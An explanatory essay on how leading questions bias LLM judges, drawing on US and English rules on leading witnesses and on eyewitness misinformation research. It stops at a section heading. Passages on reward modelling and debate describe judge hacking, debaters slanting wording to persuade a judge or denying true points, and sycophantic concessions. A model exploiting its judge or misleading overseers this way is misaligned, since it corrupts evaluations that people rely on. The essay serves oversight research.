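# Leading questions and AI judges: how framing biases model-based evaluation, and which courtroom safeguards could limit it

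## AI judges and the people who question them

An LLM judge is a large language model used to grade, compare or classify text, usually text that another model wrote. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because simpler automatic checks, such as matching an answer against a stored phrase, often fail on open-ended writing. Like a witness or a survey respondent, an LLM judge answers a question that someone else has worded.

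Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and the chatbot replies that it does not. A researcher who wants an LLM judge to check the reply could ask "Is this answer truthful?", "Is this answer untruthful?" or "This answer is truthful, right?" The reply and the medical facts are the same each time, so a judge that takes the reply to be true should answer yes, no and yes. The first two questions each mention one possibility without indicating which verdict the researcher hopes for. The third indicates that the researcher hopes for a yes, so it is a leading question, meaning one that suggests the answer the questioner wants or assumes a disputed fact. "What is the most serious error in this answer?" is leading in the second way, because it assumes there is an error and leaves the judge only to pick one.

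A question is leading when it settles the point the judge is supposed to decide. A yes-or-no question is not necessarily leading. "Is this answer untruthful?" may still bias a judge that tends to say yes to anything, a habit psychologists call acquiescence, but that bias comes from the judge's habit and not from a hint in the question. The wider term for all such effects is framing, a change in wording or presentation that leaves the facts to be judged unchanged. A marking scheme that names Canberra as the capital of Australia gives the judge the answer to accept, but it is not leading because nobody disputes the point.

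### What an LLM judge receives and returns

The judge's input is text that can contain a question or instruction, a rubric (the written criteria for scoring), the material to be judged, and any context, such as a reference solution or a few worked examples. The task author is whoever writes the question, rubric, examples and context. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) prints a typical prompt in full. It opens with a statement that the judging model is "a fair judge", then gives the instruction that the graded model received, that model's response and the rubric. The judge must return written feedback followed by a whole number from 0 to 4.

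*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats for AI judging: the judge scores one response on its own, picks the better of two, or scores a response against a reference answer. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, the judge reads the task, a reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order, and scores ten aspects of the work, from the correctness of the result to the terminology. The task author also decides what to leave out of the context. In this case, the judge is not told who or what produced the candidate's solution, which helps protect against bias.

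The task author can also be a language model. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), a model writes the rubrics for an LLM judge. The rubric writer's instructions forbid rubrics that answer the question directly or repeat any of the responses to be graded. This rules out a crude way of leading the judge, but a rubric can still favour one response more subtly, for instance by listing only the strengths that response has.

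A model-graded evaluation is a test or training process whose scores come from an LLM judge. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an evaluation as a test that gives an AI system an input and applies "grading logic" to its output. Ordinary code, a person or a model can do the grading. Code is cheap to run and reproducible, but it can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. A model can grade free-form answers, but developers have to calibrate it against human graders.

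Published benchmark scores already depend on AI judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists an "Equality Checker LLM" as the grader for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult open-answer questions on which the company compares leading models. In August 2026 the company moved grading checks from three older models to a single newer one, GPT-5.6 Luna (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Safety tests use AI judges too. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had language models grade responses from HarmBench, which concerns jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). A leading question to the judge in such a test could make the tested model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

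In training, the verdict does more than describe the model. It becomes the reward, the number that the training process pushes the model to increase. *Grad2Reward* (2026) sets out a simple version. The judge reads a query *x*, an output *o* and one criterion *c*, and answers True or False. If *w* is the weight of the criterion, then

r(x, o | c, w) = w if the judge answers True, and 0 if it answers False.

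With a weight of 2, a judge's one-word verdict is worth either two points or nothing. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ask the same judge eight times and average the votes, so six favourable votes give a reward of 0.75. Averaging removes some of the chance variation between votes, but it doesn't correct for a slanted question, because all eight votes answer the same question.

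Developers also tend to use the same reward prompt for a whole training run. A leading phrase in it can therefore affect the grade of every response from the model being trained, always in the same direction, whereas a lawyer's leading question affects one answer from one witness. The model may then learn to give responses that fit the slant. Learning to win a judge's approval by exploiting its errors instead of being right is called judge hacking.

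### Debate and consultancy

In the cases so far, the judge has graded an answer unaided. That stops working when the answer is too hard for the judge to check. Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that let a weaker overseer, either a person or a less capable model, supervise a stronger AI system. Two of its protocols matter most here because both put a judge in conversation with systems trying to persuade it.

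*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original game. Two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, each trying to maximise its own chance of winning, and the judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won. In an example about choosing a holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change sides at every step, and needs to understand only the one line of argument the debaters choose to pursue. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical matter.

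*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that some AI methods called "debate" have several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote. Those methods have no separate judge to persuade, so the term does not cover them here.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) sets out more detailed rules. The debaters have read a short story that the judge has not. The judge first writes down how likely each of two answers seems. Both debaters then submit opening statements, which may quote short passages from the story. After that, the judge and debaters take turns speaking until the judge ends the session. On each turn, the judge can ask questions, explain how the argument looks so far, and post updated probabilities, which the debaters can see.

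The scoring rules reward the judge for finding the correct answer and each debater for persuading the judge. The judge scores log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A debater scores log₂ of the probability the judge gives to that debater's own answer. If the judge continues twice and finishes at 80 per cent for the correct answer, the judge scores about −0.42, the debater who defended the correct answer about −0.32 and the opponent about −2.32. Because a debater's formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, honesty raises a debater's score only to the extent that it helps persuade the judge.

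Consultancy removes one of the debaters. The experimenters assign the remaining AI system, the consultant, one of two possible answers, with an even chance that it is the wrong one. The consultant argues for that answer, and the judge asks questions before choosing between the two. Michael and colleagues devised this as a baseline for debate and as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common practice of training models on people's ratings. In that worst case, raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, so they teach the model to sound truthful.

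In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) add a variant in which the consultant chooses its own side, and a baseline in which the judge answers the question without help. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe the consultant as trying to persuade the judge, while the judge asks questions to draw out the correct answer.

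### Who can lead whom

A task author or a debater can influence the judge, and an overseer can influence a debater or consultant.

The task author still influences the judge in a debate by telling it how to pick a winner. Irving and colleagues suggest an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." In the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues ran in 2026, the judge has to decide whether the first player's final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The same transcript could produce different winners under these two instructions, which is legitimate because they set different criteria. But the task author would be leading the judge if they kept correctness as the criterion and asked "Has the critic exposed the mistake in this solution?", because that question assumes the solution contains a mistake.

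A debater doesn't control the official question, but it writes much of what the judge reads. It can include its own questions in its argument ("Why has my opponent said nothing about the one passage that matters?") or present a contested point as one both sides accept. A consultant can do the same with no opponent to contradict it. Unlike a careless task author, a debater in training has a constant incentive to find whatever wording persuades its particular judge.

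An overseer can also lead the system under questioning. Asked "You accept, don't you, that the story never mentions a brother?", a model that tends to agree with people may concede the point even if it is false. A judge can give hints without asking questions, too. When the judge posts its current probabilities, as in the protocol of Michael and colleagues, the debaters learn which way it is leaning and can adapt.

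In consultancy, the overseer who questions the consultant is also the judge. If the judge asks a suggestive question and the consultant agrees, the judge may count that agreement as evidence for its own suggestion. The consultant can also steer the questioning. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a model's answers can affect which questions the overseer asks next.

### Witness and finder of fact

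Courts have long experience with suggestive questions, so they are an obvious place to look for remedies. But the comparison with AI judges has one serious limit, because a court divides the work among different people. A witness reports, a lawyer asks the questions, and the finder of fact (the jury, or a trial judge sitting alone) decides what happened. The U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence keep these roles apart by barring the presiding judge from testifying at the trial and jurors from testifying before the other jurors. The restriction on leading questions applies to questions put to witnesses, mainly when a side examines its own. Jurors hear the question together with the answer, so they can discount an answer that the lawyer supplied, and the opposing lawyer can object.

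An LLM judge acts as both witness and jury, because it decides the case by answering someone's question. No separate jury hears the question and allows for its slant. The score goes into a table or a training run, and readers of the table may never see the prompt.

An LLM judge is also an unusual witness. The federal rules require a witness other than an expert to have personal knowledge of the matter, and such a witness usually describes an event from memory. An LLM judge assesses text rather than an event it observed, and most of that text is still available to it when it answers. Researchers can therefore draw hypotheses about LLM judges from psychologists' findings on how suggestion distorts memory, but they have to test those hypotheses on models.

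Courts occasionally question the finder of fact. Juries normally return a general verdict, which finds for or against the plaintiff without giving grounds (*Resolving Inconsistencies in Federal Special Verdicts*). Rule 49 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* also provides for a special verdict, in which the jury makes a written finding on each issue of fact. The court may give the jury written questions that can be answered briefly, and must explain whatever the jury needs to make its findings. These questions are probably the nearest legal equivalent of a judge prompt. But the court is supposed to be neutral between the parties, while a task author may well work for the company whose model is being tested.

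The comparison is closer when an overseer questions a debater or consultant, because the system being questioned is then somewhat like a witness. The federal rules allow the trial judge to examine witnesses, so in a trial without a jury the same person can question a witness and decide the case, much as in consultancy. However, the parties may object to the trial judge's questions, and consultancy has no opposing party who could do so.

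## When courts forbid leading questions and when they allow them

In US federal courts, whether a lawyer may ask a witness leading questions depends mostly on which side called the witness. Under Rule 611(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as published by the U.S. Congress, lawyers should not lead witnesses called by their own side (direct examination) "except as necessary to develop the witness's testimony". The court should "ordinarily" allow leading questions when a lawyer questions the other side's witness (cross-examination). It should also ordinarily allow them when a party calls a hostile witness, an opponent in the case (an "adverse party") or someone identified with that opponent. The latest amendment, in the US Supreme Court's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2026), concerns hearsay and does not change this wording.

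### Open, closed, tag and fact-assuming questions

Suppose the prosecution in a theft case calls a passer-by who saw a man leave a shop. The prosecutor could start with an open question, "What did you see?", and the witness might reply, "A tall man came out in a hurry and turned left." The witness has chosen every detail of that answer. "Was he carrying anything?" is a closed question, because it can be answered yes or no, but it doesn't indicate which answer the prosecutor wants. "Was he carrying a blue sports bag?" is also closed, but here the prosecutor has supplied the detail of the bag. A trial judge might call the question leading or allow it, depending on the tone and on what the witness has already said.

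A tag question is a statement followed by a request for agreement, as in "You saw him with the blue bag, didn't you?" If the witness says "Yes", the witness has contributed only one word to the description the jury hears. A fact-assuming question makes the statement harder to notice. A witness asked "Where did he put the bag after he stole it?" may answer "In a car", and so appear to confirm a theft that the prosecutor never asked about. Lawyers often object that such a question "assumes facts not in evidence", and they can do so even on cross-examination, where tag questions are normally acceptable.

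Suppose the prosecutor asks the tag question and the defence lawyer says, "Objection, leading." If the trial judge sustains the objection, the witness does not answer and the prosecutor tries again, perhaps with "What, if anything, was he carrying?" If the trial judge overrules it, the witness answers the original question. If the witness has already said yes, the defence can ask the trial judge to strike the answer, which means telling the jury to disregard it. But the witness still remembers the blue bag, and hears any rephrased question knowing what answer the prosecutor hoped for.

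A lawyer who doesn't object to a leading question at trial usually can't challenge it on appeal. Under Rule 103, a party appealing the admission of evidence must normally have objected in time and given the specific ground, and the error must affect a substantial right. Even when these conditions are met, the appeal is unlikely to succeed. The advisory committee that drafted Rule 611 remarked on appeal courts' "almost total unwillingness to reverse" over improper leading, in notes that accompany Justia's *Rule 611. Mode and Order of Interrogation and Presentation* (2010). The committee thought trial judges should control the matter and deliberately worded the rule as advice. The New York State Bar Association complains that some trial judges have made the opposite mistake, refusing to let lawyers lead witnesses who really were adverse, and that appeal courts have let those rulings stand.

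### Why the witness's loyalties matter

People who testify for a side often want it to win. They may work for that side or have gone over their evidence with its lawyer, and they have little reason to dispute the lawyer's wording. If the lawyer says, "The driver was on his phone, wasn't he?", such a witness may well agree, even if they remember only that the driver was looking down, and the jury then hears the lawyer's account as the witness's testimony.

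The opposing lawyer may ask leading questions on cross-examination. A textbook chapter, *§ 20.03 Leading Questions*, explains that the law assumes the witness is less susceptible to suggestion at that stage. For example, if the lawyer asks, "You couldn't really see the driver from there, could you?", the witness might reply, "I could, I was ten feet away."

The permission to lead on cross-examination does not extend to a witness who is friendly to the questioner. Suppose a patient suing for malpractice calls the defendant doctor to the stand, and the doctor's own lawyer then questions the doctor. This is formally cross-examination, but the textbook's view is that the lawyer should not lead, because the doctor is a friendly witness. The advisory committee chose the word "ordinarily" to cover such cases, which it described as cross-examination "in form only and not in fact". Its other example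 is an insured defendant who is friendly to the plaintiff, perhaps because the insurer will pay the damages.

The hostile-witness rule covers the reverse situation, in which a party has called someone who would rather not help it. An older federal rule for civil cases automatically treated only the opposing party and its officers, directors and managing agents as hostile. The committee thought this was too narrow and added witnesses "identified with" an adverse party. The textbook's examples include an employee, a girlfriend and an investigating agent. Congress extended the provision to criminal cases, although the Senate committee warned that it may be hard to tell in those cases who is identified with whom. The Senate committee also understood the rule to cover a witness who is "hostile in fact", whatever the witness's formal connection to the parties.

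A few exceptions are based on need rather than the witness's loyalty. The advisory committee lists witnesses who can't remember any more, children, adults who have difficulty communicating, and preliminary matters that nobody disputes. A lawyer can save time by asking "You're a nurse at the county hospital?" because no one will contest the answer. If a witness has named three of the four people at a meeting and can't recall the last, asking "Was Mr Hale there?" may be the only way to get any further. That question could still suggest an answer to the witness, so the trial judge has to decide whether the help is worth the risk.

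### Witnesses who cannot resist

The exception for children lets a lawyer use leading questions to prompt a child who might otherwise say very little. On cross-examination, the opposing lawyer may normally ask leading questions because the witness is expected to push back, but a small child may just agree with an adult. (The next section describes psychologists' experiments on this.) English courts have therefore limited leading questions to children even on cross-examination.

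The change began with *R v Barker* (2010), a decision mainly about when a young child is competent to testify. A girl aged four and a half had given evidence about a sexual offence committed when she was under three. Cooper and Wurtzel (2010) explain in *Through the eyes of child* that the defence asked the Court of Appeal to set extra conditions for young witnesses, and the court refused. A child, like an adult, is competent if she can understand the questions and give answers that others can understand. Counsel could still challenge the girl, but the court said that an advocate should be able to put the essentials of the defence case in "short, simple questions". At the trial, defence counsel had asked her at once whether everyone tells fibs and what happens if you don't want to get into trouble. She answered only the part about trouble. Counsel argued that she had not followed him, but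 the court took her reply as evidence that she had.

Later that year the court considered a case in which a girl had contradicted her original allegations under cross-examination. According to LCCSA's *R v (1) W (2) M (2010)* (2010), a case note from a London solicitors' association, the court held that the jury was entitled to conclude that she was not agreeing "in any meaningful way", because counsel had put direct suggestions to her and indicated the answers he wanted.

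The Court of Appeal's *Edwards, R. v* (2011) describes a trial judge who intervened during questioning. The witness, a six-year-old girl, was giving evidence about injuries she had suffered about eighteen months earlier. Defence counsel, whom the appeal judges called gentle and skilful, put a series of statements to her about the evening, and she said yes to most of them. The trial judge stopped him and asked for more open questions. When counsel then tried "Simon didn't stay in your room, did he?", the judge pointed out that he could ask which room Simon had slept in. A little later, counsel asked the girl whether she was just agreeing with him. The judge interrupted again and explained that open questions would test her memory instead of her "ability to agree or disagree".

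The defendant appealed, arguing that these limits had stopped his lawyer from challenging the child's account and had made the trial look one-sided. The prosecution replied that young children are afraid to contradict adults, so a direct accusation of lying can make them give in whether or not they were telling the truth. The appeal judges upheld the conviction. They thought a blunt "Simon did not punch you in the tummy, did he?" would have risked confusing the child without helping anyone. They also relied on the fact that the jury had heard the defence in other ways. The jury knew that the defendant denied the assault, heard his lawyer suggest other possible causes of the injuries to two doctors, and was instructed to allow for the difficulty the defence had faced. The ruling is therefore weaker authority where a suggestive question is the only way to raise the defence.

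Since then, English courts have tried to settle how questions will be asked before the witness appears. Counsel's *Clear direction* quotes the 2014 decision in *R v Lubemba*, in which the Court of Appeal said it would expect a "ground rules hearing" in every case with a vulnerable witness, except in very exceptional circumstances. There, the trial judge and the lawyers discuss the length of questioning, the breaks and the kind of questions allowed, and the judge may invite the defence to write out its questions in advance. The judgment also said that "Advocates must adapt to the witness, not the other way round", as quoted in the Advocate's Gateway's *Ground rules hearings and the fair treatment of vulnerable people in court* (2019).

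The rules now in force keep this approach. Chapter 6 of the Criminal Practice Directions covers the "appropriate questioning of vulnerable witnesses" (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Summary of New Criminal Practice Directions 2023*, 2023). The November 2025 amendment added only a provision on animals in court to that chapter (Judiciary of England and Wales, *Fourth Amendment to the Criminal Practice Directions 2023*, 2025). *Vulnerable Witnesses in the Crown Court* (Thompson, 2026) includes in the protected group everyone under 18, people with certain disorders or disabilities, witnesses whose fear or distress is likely to impair their evidence, and complainants in sexual cases.

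However, Cooper, Doak and colleagues found in *Cross-Examination Compared* that English law does not give vulnerable defendants who testify the same treatment as other vulnerable witnesses, even though a defendant may be just as suggestible. *Best evidence or best interests?* reports that the older view of cross-examination still dominates in Australia and New Zealand.

### Putting the contradiction to the witness

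Limiting suggestive questions has a drawback, because witnesses also learn from them what the other side disputes. English law treats that notice as a matter of fairness under a rule named after an 1893 libel case. Sterling Law's *Browne v Dunn* reproduces the judgment. Dunn, a solicitor, had drawn up a document in which nine residents of Hampstead asked him to take their neighbour Browne before the magistrates for annoying them. Browne sued for libel, claiming the whole document was a sham. Six of the signatories testified that they had engaged Dunn. Browne's lawyers never suggested to any of them that this was untrue, and declined to question some of them at all, but then asked the jury to disbelieve them. The jury awarded Browne £20. The Court of Appeal overturned the verdict, and the House of Lords agreed.

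Lord Herschell explained that a party who means to attack a witness's truthfulness must give the witness a chance to explain while still in the witness box. He thought even an excessive cross-examination could be fairer than staying silent and accusing the witness later. He made an exception when the witness already had clear notice of the challenge.

The modern rule covers more than accusations of lying. In the UK Supreme Court case *TUI UK Ltd v Griffiths* (2023), a holidaymaker sued a travel company over a stomach illness and relied on an expert's report about its cause. The company called no expert of its own on that issue and did not cross-examine his. It criticised the report only in its closing argument, and the trial judge accepted the criticisms. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this had denied the holidaymaker a fair trial. It also listed seven situations in which a court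 may relax the rule, including trivial points, obvious mistakes in the report, assertions made without reasoning, and cases where the expert has already had a proper chance to respond. A similar but narrower US federal rule, Rule 613(b), requires that a witness have an opportunity to explain or deny an earlier inconsistent statement before the other side proves it with outside evidence, unless the court orders otherwise.

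A lawyer can meet this duty without a tag question. "You signed that paper only to annoy Mr Browne, didn't you?" gives the witness notice of the accusation, but so does "Mr Browne says the paper was a sham. What do you say to that?" The second version attributes the accusation to Mr Browne and lets the witness answer at length. In *Edwards*, where even a question like the second might have been too much for the child, the trial judge arranged for the jury to learn the defence case by other means.

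### A test for AI judges, debaters and consultants

These rules suggest judging a leading question by who asks it, whether the person answering tends to agree with the questioner, and whether that person can resist the suggestion. This test is an inference from the rules and cases, and the law follows it only roughly, as the treatment of vulnerable defendants shows. The last two points need separate attention because a child may have no wish to help the defence and still be unable to resist its lawyer's suggestions.

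| Who is asking | Does the witness tend to agree? | Can the witness resist? | May the lawyer lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The side that called a friendly witness | Yes | Probably, but has little reason to | No, apart from limited exceptions |
| The opposing side, questioning an adult | No | Usually | Ordinarily yes |
| A party's own lawyer, in a "cross-examination" | Yes | Probably, but has little reason to | No |
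| The side that called a hostile witness | No | Usually | Ordinarily yes |
| The opposing side, questioning a young child in England | Often | Often not | Only within limits that the trial judge sets |

The person questioning an LLM judge is the task author, who may have a stake in the result. How readily the judge agrees with suggestions has to be measured, and probably differs between models. The judge can check a suggestion against the text, which the girl in *Edwards* could not do, but many prompts accept only a number or a single word such as "True", which leaves no room to dispute the question. The closest legal situation is direct examination, so prompts should not lead the judge by default.

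The exception for undisputed matters carries over easily to AI judges. "The answer below is in German" does no harm if it is true and the judge does not have to assess the language. The exception for developing testimony is more doubtful. If a judge's evaluation omits half of a long answer, the task author might reasonably prompt it to evaluate the rest. But a follow-up such as "Did you notice the error in paragraph six?" would also supply the verdict. A single rule may not suit every item either, because a judge that is unaffected by a slanted question about simple arithmetic may be swayed by one about a proof that is almost too hard for it.

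A debater facing its opponent's questions looks much more like an adverse witness. Its score depends on persuading the judge, so it has an incentive to reject damaging suggestions. That would justify leading questions if the debater actually resists them, making it "hostile in fact," in the Senate committee's phrase. Two copies of an agreeable model instructed to take opposite sides may produce a cross-examination in form only. A researcher could test a debater's resistance by giving it suggestions known to be false and counting how many it accepts. However, a debater rewarded for winning also has an incentive to deny suggestions that are true.

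It is less clear whether to allow leading questions when the judge or a human overseer questions a debater. In court, lawyers can be expected to suggest answers that help their own side. A judge or overseer has no side and may suggest an answer that helps or hurts the debater without knowing which. A debater has reason to resist a question like "That passage doesn't support you, does it?" But it may readily accept the suggestion in "So that passage settles it?", and the exchange then works like a friendly direct examination. The test therefore has to consider both who is asking and whether the suggested answer helps the debater.

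This matters most in consultancy, which has no opponent. A consultant arguing for an assigned answer will probably resist suggestions against that answer and adopt suggestions in its favour, even mistaken ones. If the consultant chose its own side, as in the variant Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024, it is harder to predict whether it will defend its answer or give way to the judge. In both versions, the principle of *Browne v Dunn* supports asking the consultant about an apparent contradiction before counting it against its answer. An open question such as "How does that fit with the date in the second paragraph?" would do this without indicating which explanation the judge expects.

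## How suggestive questions change what witnesses report

Courts restrict leading questions because they expect some witnesses to adopt the questioner's words. Psychologists have tested that expectation by showing people a film of an accident or a crime, questioning them about it in different ways and comparing their answers with what the film showed. Much of this research builds on experiments Elizabeth Loftus ran at the University of Washington in the 1970s. Her participants were mostly students with no stake in the outcome, so the results reflect the effect of suggestion alone, not the loyalty that makes a friendly witness willing to agree.

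### "Smashed" and "hit"

In the best-known experiment on suggestive questions, *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents. After each film, the students described the accident and answered questions about it. Nine students read the question "About how fast were the cars going when they hit each other?", and four other groups of nine read the same question, each with a different verb in place of "hit". The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

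The students were bad at estimating speed. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the average estimate was 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph and 36.1 mph for one at 40. A student unsure whether to say 30 or 40 mph might therefore have chosen the higher number because the question used the word "smashed", without remembering the crash any differently. Alternatively, the word might have changed the memory itself.

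To test whether a question's wording changes a witness's memory or only the answer, Loftus and Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the remaining 50 nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. The gap between the "smashed" and "hit" groups persisted among students who had given similar speeds. Of those who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27 per cent of the "smashed" group and 9 per cent of the "hit" group reported glass.

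Loftus and Palmer proposed that what the students saw had merged with information from the question into one memory. That is plausible, but the result doesn't prove it. A student who didn't clearly remember whether there was broken glass could have remembered the experimenter saying "smashed" and guessed that there was.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating the speed result. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, list three earlier attempts that found no effect of the verb and two that found it only under certain conditions, for instance among 7th and 8th graders but not among younger children or college students. FORRT's *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records another failed replication from 2017, in which participants watched a collision in a sports match.

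Holmes and colleagues then ran their own experiments online with 1,204 people and a nine-second clip of a crash. They compared "smashed" with "hit", and later "smashed" with "contacted", a pair that participants rated as very different in force. Neither comparison produced an overall difference in estimated speed. People who wrote only a short description of the crash beforehand were more likely to show the expected effect than people who wrote a long one. The effect was also more likely among people who saw only a modest difference in severity between "smashed" and "contacted", perhaps because a word that plainly doesn't fit the film is easier to discount. Both patterns come from exploratory analyses and need confirming.

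Unlike the original, the new experiments ran online, used one clip instead of seven, and involved people who have probably seen far more filmed crashes than students had in 1974. The original is also hard to reconstruct. Zwaan's *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope* describes preparations for a replication in about 20 languages and reports that Loftus no longer remembers many of the details. She did recall that the students may have heard glass breaking. If they did, some of the 16 who reported broken glass may have combined a real sound with the experimenter's word. Until the large replication has results, the verb effect is too uncertain to support any prediction about AI judges.

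### Questions that assume a fact

The evidence is better for questions that presuppose a false fact. In one experiment in *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975), 150 students watched a video of a car accident. Half had to say how fast a white sports car was going "when it passed the barn", although the video showed no barn, and half answered the same question without the mention of a barn. A week later, 17.3 per cent of the first group said they had seen a barn, compared with 2.7 per cent of the second.

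To test whether the students had merely remembered hearing the word "barn", Loftus used a film shot from inside a car that hits a baby carriage. One group answered direct questions about five things that were not in the film, such as "Did you see a school bus in the film?" Another group answered questions that assumed those things were there, such as "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A third group was not asked about them. A week later, all three groups answered the direct questions. The first group wrongly said yes 15.6 per cent of the time, the second 29.2 per cent and the third 8.4 per cent. Questions that assumed an object was there therefore led to more false reports than questions that only mentioned it. The direct questions, which are closed but not leading, may also have led to some false reports.

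False numbers had a similar effect. After a film in which eight demonstrators disrupted a class, Loftus asked some students about "the four demonstrators" and others about "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, the first group remembered an average of 6.4 demonstrators and the second remembered 8.9. Only a tenth of each group repeated the number from the question, so most of the difference came from students whose estimates had moved part of the way towards it.

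A leading question can also make a report more accurate if what it assumes is true, but the extra accuracy comes from the questioner. Students asked how fast a car was going "when it ran the stop sign" were more likely to report the sign, which was there, than those asked how fast it was going when it turned right (53 per cent against 35).

Even the word "the" can introduce such an assumption. Loftus summarises an experiment she ran with Guido Zanni in which 100 students watched a film of a multiple-car accident. Half answered questions such as "Did you see a broken headlight?" and half answered questions such as "Did you see the broken headlight?", which implies that there was one. Students who read "the" were more likely to report seeing the object, whether or not it was in the film.

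In *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions*, Murphy and Greene (2016) tested the same idea with a video of an office theft. One version showed a fairly bare room and the other showed the room with 51 extra objects, but neither contained a stapler. The first run had 111 participants, who were visitors to a university open evening. Among those who saw the cluttered room, 83 per cent answered correctly when the question mentioned "a stapler", but only 17 per cent did when it mentioned "the stapler". In the bare room, accuracy fell much less, from 91 to 74 per cent. A repeat with 270 students found smaller drops, from 58 to 28 per cent in the cluttered room and from 83 to 76 per cent in the bare one. In the repeat, the extra effect of clutter was no longer statistically reliable once Murphy and Greene corrected for the number of tests they had run.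 Changing one word can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, but the size of the effect varied widely between two runs of the same experiment.

### The three-stage experiment

Questions, newspaper reports and other witnesses can all give a witness false information. Psychologists call the resulting distortion the misinformation effect. They usually study it by showing participants an event, giving them misleading information about it and then testing their memory. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025), in *The history of an idea*, count many hundreds of such studies. They report that people are more likely to accept misinformation long after the event, probably because they are less able to notice the discrepancy.

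O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase …*, used the design to separate hearing a false detail several times from hearing it from several people, which often happen together in real cases. Their participants watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three interviews with supposed witnesses. The interviews misstated six details, for instance calling the bank "City Towers" instead of "City Central", and omitted six others. The final test offered the true and the false version of each detail.

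In the first experiment, which had 267 participants, people chose the true version of a detail about 69 per cent of the time when the interviews had left it out, and 51 per cent when the interviews had included a false version, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Reading the false detail three times instead of once lowered accuracy from 56 to 46 per cent, but whether one witness or three had supplied it made no reliable difference. The second experiment replaced the transcripts with videos of different actresses to make the number of witnesses obvious, and the number still made no difference. Repetition lowered accuracy in three of the four comparisons across the two experiments, and a pooled analysis of 19 results from 12 studies also found a repetition effect. O’Donnell and colleagues suggest that people rely on how easily a detail comes to mind and pay little attention to who vouched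 for it.

Misinformation also made the participants' confidence less informative. Confident answers were more often correct for details that the interviews had left out, but for details on which participants had been misled, accuracy in the first experiment stayed near 50 per cent at every level of confidence. A jury that trusts a witness for sounding sure would therefore often be wrong about details on which the witness had been misled.

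Letting witnesses give their own account before anyone can mislead them has had mixed results. In earlier work that LaPaglia and Chan (2019) describe in *Telling a good story*, taking a memory test first made people less susceptible to misinformation in questions but more susceptible to it in a story. Their later experiments suggest that context mattered more than format. An early test raised suggestibility when the misinformation came with plenty of surrounding detail about the event, whether in a story or in questions.

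### Has the memory changed, or only the answer?

Psychologists have disagreed about the cause of the misinformation effect since the 1980s. The false detail might alter or block the original memory. Both memories might survive, leaving the witness unsure which came from the event and which from the later report. Or the witness might have no memory of the original detail and answer with the only information available.

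In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza pointed out that the usual test cannot rule out that misled witnesses never noticed the original detail and are relying on the false report to fill the gap. Suppose 100 people watch a film of a thief with a hammer, and a test later asks whether the tool was a hammer or a screwdriver. Forty remember the hammer, and 60 never noticed the tool. Without a false report, about 30 of the 60 guess correctly, so 70 people answer correctly. If everyone first reads a report that mentions a screwdriver, perhaps 30 of the 60 choose the screwdriver because they read about it, and 15 of the other 30 guess correctly. The number of correct answers falls to 55, although nobody has lost a memory.

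McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test to offer the original item and a completely new one, such as the hammer and a wrench. Because the false report gives nobody a reason to choose the wrench, 70 people in the example should still be right unless the report has damaged the memory of the hammer. In their experiments, misled participants did as well as the others. This is evidence against damage to the original memory, but not against confusion about sources, because someone who remembers both a hammer and a screwdriver will still choose the hammer over a wrench.

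More recent work suggests that several causes operate together. Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026), in *The misinformation effect*, showed people a car accident staged in the video game Grand Theft Auto and later gave them other witnesses' statements, some of which named the wrong traffic sign. Misled participants reported the correct sign less often. The researchers then offered four possible answers instead of two and let people bet points on them, which rewards them for reporting what they believe rather than what the experimenter seems to want. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so the wish to give the expected answer explains only part of it.

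In a third experiment, Wiechert and colleagues reversed the order of the original and misleading events, and the effect disappeared. They take this as support for the view that later information overwrites or blocks earlier information, but caution that the changed order may itself have produced the result.

### Yielding and shifting

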